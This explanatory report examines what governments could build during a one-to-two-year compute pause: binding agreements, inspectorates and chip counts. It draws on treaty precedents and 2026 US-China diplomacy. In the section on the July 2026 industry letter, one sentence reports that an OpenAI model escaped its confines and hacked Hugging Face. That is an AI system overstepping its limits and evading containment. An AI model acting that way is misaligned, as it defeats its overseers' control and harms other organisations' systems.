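# Governance measures that could be built during a one-to-two-year compute pause

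## The proposed pause and what would have to be built during it

The proposed compute pause would take 90 to 99 percent of the world's computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) out of use for one to two years. Governments would use that time to agree on binding rules, hire inspectors and set the conditions under which development could resume. Compute here means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power them. Training builds or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model for its users. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, needs very large amounts of compute for both.

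### Buterin's proposal

The numbers come from *d/acc*, an essay that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, posted on his own site in January 2025. "d/acc" is his name for a programme of speeding up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. AI safety researchers had objected that such defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligent AI might be six years away. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism he had received, and in the essay he considered which regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

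His first answer was legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. He would want a means to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years" only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He proposed holding this option in reserve, for use if AI systems close to superintelligence began to show signs of catastrophic behaviour. Until then, he argued, its existence would do developers little harm.

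He justified the length by writing that "a year of 'wartime mode' can easily be worth a hundred years of work" done in complacency. (He also wrote that the value of one to two years "should not be overstated", which must be a slip for "understated".) He gave no calculation for the hundredfold ratio, which is best read as a figure of speech. But the underlying claim, that urgency gets much more done in a year, can be checked against the recorded dates of treaties, inspectorates and licensing systems that governments have set up before, sometimes in a great hurry.

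To cut compute, Buterin pointed to existing proposals that owners register their AI hardware and that someone verify its location. He also proposed a more ambitious design, in which manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would stop unless it received new digital signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check.

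The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one data centre running without keeping all of them running. Buterin cared about this property because he thought militaries were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. Relying on law alone for a shutdown makes such exemptions more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of a US race for AI supremacy, proposed that the United States first win a decisive lead and then press China into accepting limits. Buterin rejected this plan because he wanted the same limits for everyone.

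Under the three-signature rule, each body can veto all industrial AI, so a deadlock, a lost key or a cyberattack at any one of them would have the same effect as a deliberate pause. He did not discuss this drawback. The bodies would have to be very dependable, and new institutions seldom are.

Buterin called liability and the hardware switch stopgaps. He reckoned that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. A pause would have to produce something that lasts after the pause ends.

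### How the question became practical in 2026

For about a year and a half, the proposed pause was one essayist's idea. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took up a related idea in *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. They also cited a measured trend in which the length of task that AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that pace, the length would increase 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two, which gives some idea of what a pause of this length might hold back.

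Anthropic concluded that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and expected to use such an option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said the option did not yet exist because several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. It cited earlier arms-control regimes, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as having solved comparable problems. Those regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic did not think decades were available. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* recorded doubts that self-improving AI was as near as Anthropic assumed.

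On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington*, and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The letter asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of frontier AI development as it becomes automated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms prepared and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The timing helped, because about a week earlier the public had learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its confines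 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The letter is good evidence that people inside the industry want the tools to exist, but weaker evidence that they support anything like Buterin's cut, since it contains no percentage, duration or mention of chips. According to a tally that Mowshowitz quoted, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's signed, with senior people well represented. Some signatories had reservations. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather see the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine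 Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down a danger of human extinction.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that the signatories addressed Washington because they thought no company could slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, but the answer was no. In September President Trump dismissed a renewed appeal from the heads of the companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported his position that all the country needed was a smart president. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) attributed the refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China that the United States must win, and described Congress as too divided to act. On 19 November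 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported that he objected to "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gave the phrase as "robust regulation".

The US government has taken some steps short of a slowdown. According to the L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026), Trump said a day later that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but gave no specifics. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covered a meeting on 3 December about a White House accord on companies' internal controls. Neither involves a limit on compute. A worldwide cut of 90 percent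 cannot happen while the country that leads in AI refuses to take part. Garekar thought serious legislation or international cooperation unlikely before a major incident. If an incident did change minds, governments would start from whatever preparation existed on that day, so it matters how long each measure takes to build.

### Why compute is the point of control

A government that wanted to limit AI could in principle act on researchers, data, algorithms or compute. Researchers can change employers or countries, and anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects. A large data centre fills a building, draws about as much electricity as a town and needs heavy cooling. An inspector can walk through it and count the chips.

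The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines the most advanced factories need. A state with influence over one of these firms can exert control over hardware far outside its borders, as the US government already does. In November 2026, while Trump was rejecting regulation, his Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced American chips that covers data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard described it as a licence requirement meant to stop China from using American-designed processors in other countries.

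Controlling chips is useful only to the extent that AI progress depends on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that compute is strongly correlated with model capabilities and expects slower growth in compute to slow AI progress. It also notes that developers have expanded the compute used in their training runs about fivefold a year. At that rate, if a cut in compute shrank training runs in proportion, a 90 percent cut would return them to their size about 17 months earlier, and a 99 percent cut to their size nearly three years earlier. Capabilities would not fall back as far, because developers would keep what they had learned since.

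However, a developer's largest training run may not shrink in proportion to its chip supply. A developer that had used 5 percent of its chips for its largest run could repeat that run after a 90 percent cut by using half of its remaining chips. Epoch AI similarly points out that a developer short of new chips can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by devoting more of its existing chips to them. A cut in the number of chips therefore also requires rules about how the remaining chips are used.

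Enforcing those rules is harder than counting chips, because the same processors can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at them. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the incentive to cheat is enormous because whoever continues in secret may take the lead. Compute is the best thing available to monitor, but counting chips shows only how much AI work a country could be doing.

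Buterin also argued that a limit on the total stock of industrial chips would remain effective longer than a rule based on the cost of one training run, because the quality of AI results has depended heavily on available compute through several generations of the technology. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training to inference.

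### What has to exist before a pause starts

Governments need some idea of where the chips are, and some way to cut them off, from the first day of a pause. The larger the cut, the more chips they must be able to locate. If they can locate only 80 percent of the world's AI chips, they cannot cut compute by more than 80 percent, however strict their orders. A 90 percent cut allows at most 10 percent of the chips to escape, and a 99 percent cut allows at most 1 percent.

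The deeper cut also makes cheating more valuable. If one country hides 5 percent of the world's chips and everyone cuts their declared stock by 90 percent, the declared chips still running amount to 9.5 percent of the original total, and the hidden ones make up about a third of all the compute in use. With a 99 percent cut, the declared chips still running fall below 1 percent of the original total, and the hidden ones make up 84 percent of the compute in use. A prudent pause would begin near 90 percent and go further only after inspectors had confirmed the chip count.

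Buterin's signature chip could not enforce a first cut in compute if the cut were made soon, because only hardware built after manufacturers adopted the design would contain it. The chips in today's data centres would keep running without it. Export controls would not stop those chips either, since they restrict sales and do not switch off installed machines. Governments would have to order operators to shut the chips down and back the order with control over the electricity supply. Buterin distrusted this kind of legal shutdown, which could allow military exemptions, so the drafters of a first pause would have to rule out those exemptions in the text.

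Somebody must also decide beforehand what will trigger the pause. Anthropic argued that a credible pause has to specify its trigger, the conditions that lift it and who adjudicates. Governments could use the pause itself to settle the conditions for lifting it and the procedure for judging whether they have been met.

### The jobs left for the pause itself

The opening order might rest on little more than a joint statement and a set of national decrees. The first job is to turn it into a binding text that fixes the limits, gives inspectors a right of entry and attaches consequences to a breach. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, which would shorten the negotiation considerably.

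Inspectors could begin work once they had a right of entry. They would first compare each party's baseline declaration, its first full statement of the chips and sites it holds, with what they found at those sites and elsewhere. Between 1 and 10 percent of the world's AI compute would still be running, so the inspectors would also need technical checks to tell whether a site was serving hospital software or secretly training a frontier model.

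The last two jobs, licensing and safety standards, concern the restart. Under a licensing regime, a public authority would decide which developers may train large models and on what terms. It would need safety standards to judge applications, because without them it could only approve them all or refuse them all. Work on the standards can begin on the first day of the pause, since drafting them requires no access to data centres.

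### Two dates for timing a new institution

Whether these jobs fit into 24 months depends on what counts as finished. A founding date alone can be very misleading, and two dates give a fairer picture. First operation is when a body or rule does its first real work, such as an inspection or a licence decision. Full coverage is when it reaches all the sites or firms it was meant to cover.

A new agency can start work years before it reaches full coverage. In a hypothetical case, a country passes a law creating an inspectorate for its 400 chemical plants. The agency rents offices, hires and trains staff, and inspects its first plant eight months later. Its teams can inspect eight plants a month, so they need 50 months to cover them all and finish 58 months after the law passed. At 24 months, they would have inspected 128 plants, just under a third.

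Some measures become useful sooner than others. A licensing authority that oversees perhaps a dozen frontier developers is useful from its first decision. A chip count is much less useful until it is nearly complete, because a small share of hidden chips can exceed all those still running openly. Inspectors can shorten this delay by visiting the largest sites first. If the 128 plants in the example were the largest, they might hold most of the country's dangerous chemicals. Inspectors who began with the biggest data centres would likewise account for most of the chips well before they had visited most of the sites.

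## Choosing a legal form that can take effect within weeks or months

The joint statement and national orders that open a pause would not give inspectors from one country the right to enter data centres in another. Both governments have to agree on a legal instrument for that, and they need it early. If negotiations took 20 months of a two-year pause, inspectors would have four months to use it.

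Governments could conclude a full treaty and create an agency to run it. They could also reach an interim political agreement, ask the United Nations Security Council for a resolution, or take matching measures under their own national laws. These options differ in who has to consent, how soon the limits apply and how easily a government can withdraw.

### Who must consent, and who can walk away

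A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and most states consent in two steps. A representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, usually after a vote at home. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Until it ratifies, a signatory should do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't have to carry out the terms. A treaty usually enters into force, meaning it becomes legally binding, only after a set number of states have ratified it. A state that wants to leave after that must give notice, which is 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

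An interim political deal needs only the leaders' agreement, so it can start within weeks. It is also the easiest legal form to abandon. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in a televised speech. He needed nobody's permission because his predecessor had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty.

The UN Security Council can bind all 193 UN members at once, because Article 25 of the UN Charter requires them to carry out its decisions. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, the Council ordered all states to freeze terrorists' funds. Repealing a resolution takes another vote, so one permanent member can keep it in force unless the text contains an expiry date.

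But the Council can't coerce its permanent members, since each would veto any penalty against itself. They include the United States and China, the two states that a compute pause most needs to restrain. A resolution would be useful mainly for extending a deal those two had already made to all other states. The Council did something similar in July 2015, when it endorsed the full nuclear deal with Iran six days after negotiators finished it.

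Matching national measures can take effect even faster. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and its ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps in reply eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and American officials have never been sure how fully Russia carried out its side.

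A country's own courts can also strike down a national order. President Truman seized the American steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because Congress had not given him the power. An American president who ordered private data centres to shut down without a new law would probably face a similar challenge, and could lose within two months.

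### Where the slow agreements lost their time

The best-known models for an AI agency are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons; and the body that monitors for nuclear tests. All three took far longer than two years to set up, for different reasons. The table divides that time into negotiation, ratification and building, and adds two agreements that took effect quickly.

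| Agreement | Negotiation | Agreed text to legal or practical effect | Building after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 35 months (December 1953 to October 1956) | 9 months (to July 1957) | 42 months to the first safeguards rules (January 1961) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nearly 13 years (1980 to January 1993) | 51 months (to April 1997) | Under 2 months to the first inspections (June 1997) |
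| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 32 months (January 1994 to September 1996) | More than 30 years, and still not in force | Monitoring stations work already, but on-site inspections cannot begin |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 57 months (October 1958 to August 1963) | 2 months (to October 1963) | None, because it had no inspections |
| Interim nuclear deal with Iran | About 8 months (March to November 2013) | 2 months (to January 2014) | None, because inspectors were already in Iran |

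President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. At first the Soviet Union would not discuss the proposal without a ban on nuclear weapons, and it joined the drafting only in 1955. A conference of about 80 states approved the Statute in October 1956. Ratification then went quickly, because only 18 states had to ratify the Statute, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

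Most of the IAEA's delays came after it was founded. Its members disagreed about whether it should inspect anyone, and India saw inspections as a burden the nuclear powers were placing on poorer countries. The first safeguards rules, in January 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. Comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country, came only after another treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The IAEA's board approved a model agreement in 1971, and Finland became the first country to put one into force in February 1972, more than 18 years after Eisenhower's speech.

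Chemical weapons negotiators, by contrast, spent over a decade in Geneva on the text, including very detailed inspection rules, so inspectors could start within weeks of entry into force. Ratification then delayed entry into force. Article XXI set it at 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after the convention opened for signature. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification in October 1996. The United States and Russia held by far the largest stockpiles, but the United States ratified only four days before the convention took effect, and Russia about six months after. A compute pause of one to two years would be over by the time a treaty with the same two-year minimum could take effect.

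The test-ban treaty shows the risk of requiring too many countries to ratify. It cannot take effect until it is ratified by all 44 states that its drafters listed as having nuclear reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023. The United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need, both signed in 1996, but the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 and China has never ratified it.

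Drafters can avoid some of these delays. They could write an AI treaty to take effect as soon as the United States and China have ratified it, so that no third country could delay it. But 34 senators would still be enough to defeat the treaty in the US Senate. The clause also wouldn't shorten negotiations over what inspectors may see, which took the longest for both nuclear and chemical weapons.

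### Two agreements that took effect in about two months

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 11 days. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It entered into force on 10 October, less than three months after the Moscow talks began.

However, the three governments had been talking about a test ban since October 1958. They had failed to agree on underground tests, which instruments abroad could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would accept no more than two or three visits a year. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft that excluded underground tests. The Moscow negotiators could work from that idea, and the treaty covers only the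 atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could detect a test from a distance.

Negotiators were able to finish the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty quickly because they left underground tests out of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not join, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later. A quick AI agreement could have similar gaps if it covered only the big data centres that satellites can find, since developers would then have a reason to move their work to smaller sites.

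On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (the five permanent members of the Security Council plus Germany) agreed on an interim six-month nuclear deal that included inspections. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, dilute or convert the more enriched uranium it already had, and let inspectors into its two main enrichment plants every day. In return, it would get about $7 billion in sanctions relief. The parties settled the technical details over the next seven weeks, and the deal took effect on 20 January 2014.

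The interim deal with Iran could start so soon because the IAEA was already there. Iran had had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, and the inspectors knew the plants, the staff and the accounts. The deal gave them more frequent access to sites they had visited for years. No inspector has yet made a routine visit to an AI data centre under an international agreement, so an AI deal would have to create a new inspection system.

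The deal also took much longer to replace than the negotiators had planned. They extended it in July 2014, again that November, and then by a few days at a time until they reached the full agreement on 14 July 2015. That agreement took practical effect in January 2016, almost 26 months after the interim one. At the same pace, a two-year compute pause would end before its permanent agreement took effect, so the interim deal would have to be good enough to govern the entire pause.

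### Starting work before ratification

Governments have two ways to begin carrying out a treaty before it enters into force. One is provisional application, under which states apply all or part of it from an agreed date while ratification continues. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. A state can end its own provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join the treaty.

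Provisional application can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the main rules for world trade after the Second World War, applied provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Provisional application can also bind states quite firmly. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaking the treaty's terms, and Russia fought the award in the courts for years.

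For a compute pause, the most valuable clauses to apply provisionally would be those on declarations and the right of entry. But a government can provisionally apply only what its constitution and existing laws allow. If an American president has no legal power to open a private company's data centre to Chinese inspectors, Congress would have to pass a law granting it first.

The other device is a preparatory commission, a temporary body that the signatories set up to hire staff, draft manuals and buy equipment before the permanent agency exists. The IAEA had one from the day its Statute opened for signature. The chemical weapons commission began work in February 1993 and trained inspectors during the four years before the permanent agency opened, which is why the first inspections began so soon after the opening.

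The test-ban commission has been preparing since November 1996. It has built more than 300 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But it can't send inspectors to a suspected test site, because that power begins only when the treaty enters into force.

The two devices complement each other because provisional application can give inspectors a right of entry and a preparatory commission can supply the inspectors. Both require a signed text, but could start within weeks of signature.

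### The 2025 draft agreement

A full draft agreement on AI already exists, though no government wrote it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published it, with commentary on the precedents, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. They want to hold back superintelligence well beyond two years, until researchers know how to make it safe, which the group thinks could take decades.

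Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an Executive Council. Other states with particular leverage over AI could join the Council later, and as many countries as possible would join the agreement. The Council is kept small so that few governments have to consent when the rules need changing. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to distrust each other, so they also leave room for each to verify compliance by its own means.

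The limits apply to training runs and are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is fairly strict. By the estimates Scher and colleagues cite, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

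Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the upper limit in about 29 days, and ten would reach the lower limit in the same time. An authority that wanted to catch every run above the lower limit would therefore have to know about clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

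Buterin's plan, by contrast, limits the total stock of working chips. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, so most chips could keep running under supervision. Their draft would cost the economy less than a 90 percent cut in compute, but it depends more on distinguishing training from inference. A pause could combine the two approaches by applying the training limits to the 1 to 10 percent of compute that stays on.

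Scher and colleagues also set out a staged start that builds up to the full agreement. The two governments could appoint an Executive Council within weeks. Each could ban the largest training runs by national order on the first day, though the American order would carry the same legal risk as Truman's. Tracking of newly made chips could begin within months, because so few factories make them.

Finding the chips that companies already own would take longer. The draft relies on intelligence agencies and police to find them, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption and whistleblowers. Two years might be enough for the large sites.

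The remaining parts seem unachievable in that time. The draft restricts research into AI algorithms and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Legislatures would have to define which research is illegal, and in the United States opponents would surely challenge such a law as a limit on free speech. Worldwide membership would also take longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention took nearly four years to reach 65 ratifications, and it had far broader political support than an AI ban has now.

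A deal between the United States and China might provide most of the time a short pause is meant to provide, so worldwide membership may be less urgent. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making anyone else comply, the next competitor would catch up "likely in a couple of years", which is about as long as the pause itself. The estimate is rough, and it would be too long if companies moved their chips or staff to a third country, so the two governments would at least have to control exports from the first day.

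Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The only standing forum where the US and Chinese governments could prepare such a deal is their AI dialogue, which is new and modest. They first held it in September 2026, as part of the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported. During President Xi's state visit to Washington at the end of that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

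The United States and China published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text used "AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026". Both describe the forum's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on AI development.

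Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Shared testing methods would help at the end of a pause, when someone must judge whether a model is safe, but they would not help anyone count chips.

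Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and the two governments had yet to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

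The value of that understanding is unclear. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is a weaker legal form than even the interim deal with Iran, which had a published text.

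It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have publicised a result by early December. The opinion piece, by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

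The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a trade dispute can easily disrupt it. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that a series of American measures departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Its list included new limits on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*. A pause would need these same tools to keep chips out of third countries, and China currently sees them as an attempt to hold it back.

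### Would the fast precedents hold for AI?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the interim deal with Iran took effect about two months after governments settled their texts, but that does not mean any two governments could move as quickly on any subject. Lists of how long treaties took also leave out failed proposals, such as the Baruch Plan. This was a United States proposal in June 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union never accepted it.

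Of the advantages the two fast cases had, the small number of parties carries over best to an AI pause. Two governments could begin one, fewer than in either fast case. They would still need help from the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. China does not accept that Taiwan can sign treaties as a state, but diplomats have solved that problem before. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States.

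Iran was also a weak state under heavy pressure. Sanctions had cut its oil exports by more than half in about two years. Nobody can put that kind of pressure on China or the United States. Washington has some leverage over China through chips, and Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. Yet Bessent said that China was ordering few of them while it built up its own industry. He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, China would gain from a freeze and the United States would give something up, so the pressure would have to fall on the United States, the stronger side.

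A crisis that frightens both governments could push them to agree. The Moscow talks of 1963 came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown both leaders how close they were to nuclear war. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect, but only if both governments drew the same lesson from it. Each might instead conclude that it needed to get ahead faster.

Long preparation is the condition that governments could still create. The 1963 negotiations followed almost five years of argument, and the negotiators knew which issue to drop. Those who dealt with Iran could draw on a decade of earlier talks and a working inspectorate. Inspectors also reached Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013 within weeks, but they were backed by Security Council resolutions and dealing with fairly weak governments. On AI, the United States and China have a forum that may have met only once or twice, and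 a draft treaty from a private research institute.

The most practical choice is therefore for the United States and China to issue matching orders on the first day, sign a short interim agreement soon after, and leave the full treaty for later. The interim agreement's inspection clauses would apply provisionally, and a preparatory commission would be at work. If officials had already agreed on the text before the crisis, the interim agreement could plausibly be in operation within two or three months. If they started from nothing, the Iran deal seems a better guide, with eight months of talks and two more for the technical details. At that pace, ten months of the pause would pass before inspections began.

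## Setting up an inspectorate and taking the first count of chips

Once inspectors had a right of entry, they would first establish how many AI chips each country has and where. Governments have set up weapons inspectorates quickly before. The United States created one for a missile treaty in 1988, the UN created one for Iraq in 1991, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a mission to Syria in 2013. All three began inspections within about five months. But undeclared weapons turned up later in all three cases, and inspectors in Syria were still finding them in 2026.

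### From a declaration to a verified count

The count would begin with each government's baseline declaration. A useful declaration would list every site with its address, owner, floor plan and power supply, and every AI chip by model and serial number. Nuclear operators already give the IAEA a similar itemised list of the nuclear material at a plant, with its type, quantity, form and location. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. One of its proposals is a "hardware inventory report" covering the chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data centre. The receiving authority would keep the report confidential.

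Krawec considered how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it needed several governments, who would want it and how long it would take. She rated the hardware inventory low on feasibility because no existing international authority could demand one. An agreement on a pause would create that authority, so her rating is of little use for judging how hard the inventory would be afterwards.

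She rated voluntary reporting by companies higher, and also rated a public database of open sources highly. The IAEA has a database of this kind, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check by hand. Researchers could build an AI version before any pause without government permission. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with it on the day they arrived.

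Manufacturers' sales records would be a more exact check. Suppose they show that a country bought 1,000,000 AI chips. The country declares 930,000 and has documents showing it scrapped 20,000 and resold 30,000 abroad. That leaves 20,000 chips unaccounted for, or 2 percent of its purchases, which is more than twice as many as the country would keep running after a 99 percent cut.

Sales records have gaps, though. Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China through third countries, and China holds the records of its own chipmakers. The United States has little data of its own to fill these gaps because it dropped its 2023 reporting requirement for large computing clusters in January 2025.

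Electricity bills are a rougher check. An H100 chip uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, networking and cooling, so a site that declares 50,000 of them should draw about 70 megawatts at full load. If the site's bills from before the pause show 100 megawatts, its declaration may be about 20,000 chips short. Cooling systems and workloads vary too much for inspectors to detect a 1 percent shortfall from bills, but they could well detect that a whole building had been left out of the declaration.

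Inspectors would then visit the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, since neither needs new technology. In a pause, they would also seal the chips that owners had switched off. A seal is a numbered tag or loop of cable that breaks visibly if someone opens the door or cabinet it fastens. With seals on the cabinets and cameras at the exits, returning inspectors would check that the seals were intact and the recordings had no breaks, instead of counting everything again.

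Most discrepancies would have ordinary explanations, such as a mistyped serial number or a faulty chip that had gone back to the manufacturer. The agreement should give the owner a few days to explain each one. After that, inspectors should be able to interview staff, read shipping papers and visit the place where the chip is supposed to have gone. Without a deadline, an evasive government could delay its answer until the pause ended.

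### Why inspectors would follow the chips

An inspectorate could also look for secret data centres directly, using satellite images and electricity data. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and buildings, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because of distributed training, in which several sites train one model over long-distance links. As the technique improves, a government could spread a banned training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. They suggest inspectors may have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips. Such a site would draw about 7 megawatts, roughly as much as a medium-sized factory, and would be hard to spot in satellite images.

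Advanced chips, by contrast, come from so few factories that inspectors could record each new chip as it left and follow it to its destination. A government could then stock a secret site only with chips sold before the tracking began. That supply would shrink as the chips wore out or became obsolete, but it would hardly shrink during a pause of one or two years, so inspectors would still have to find the older chips.

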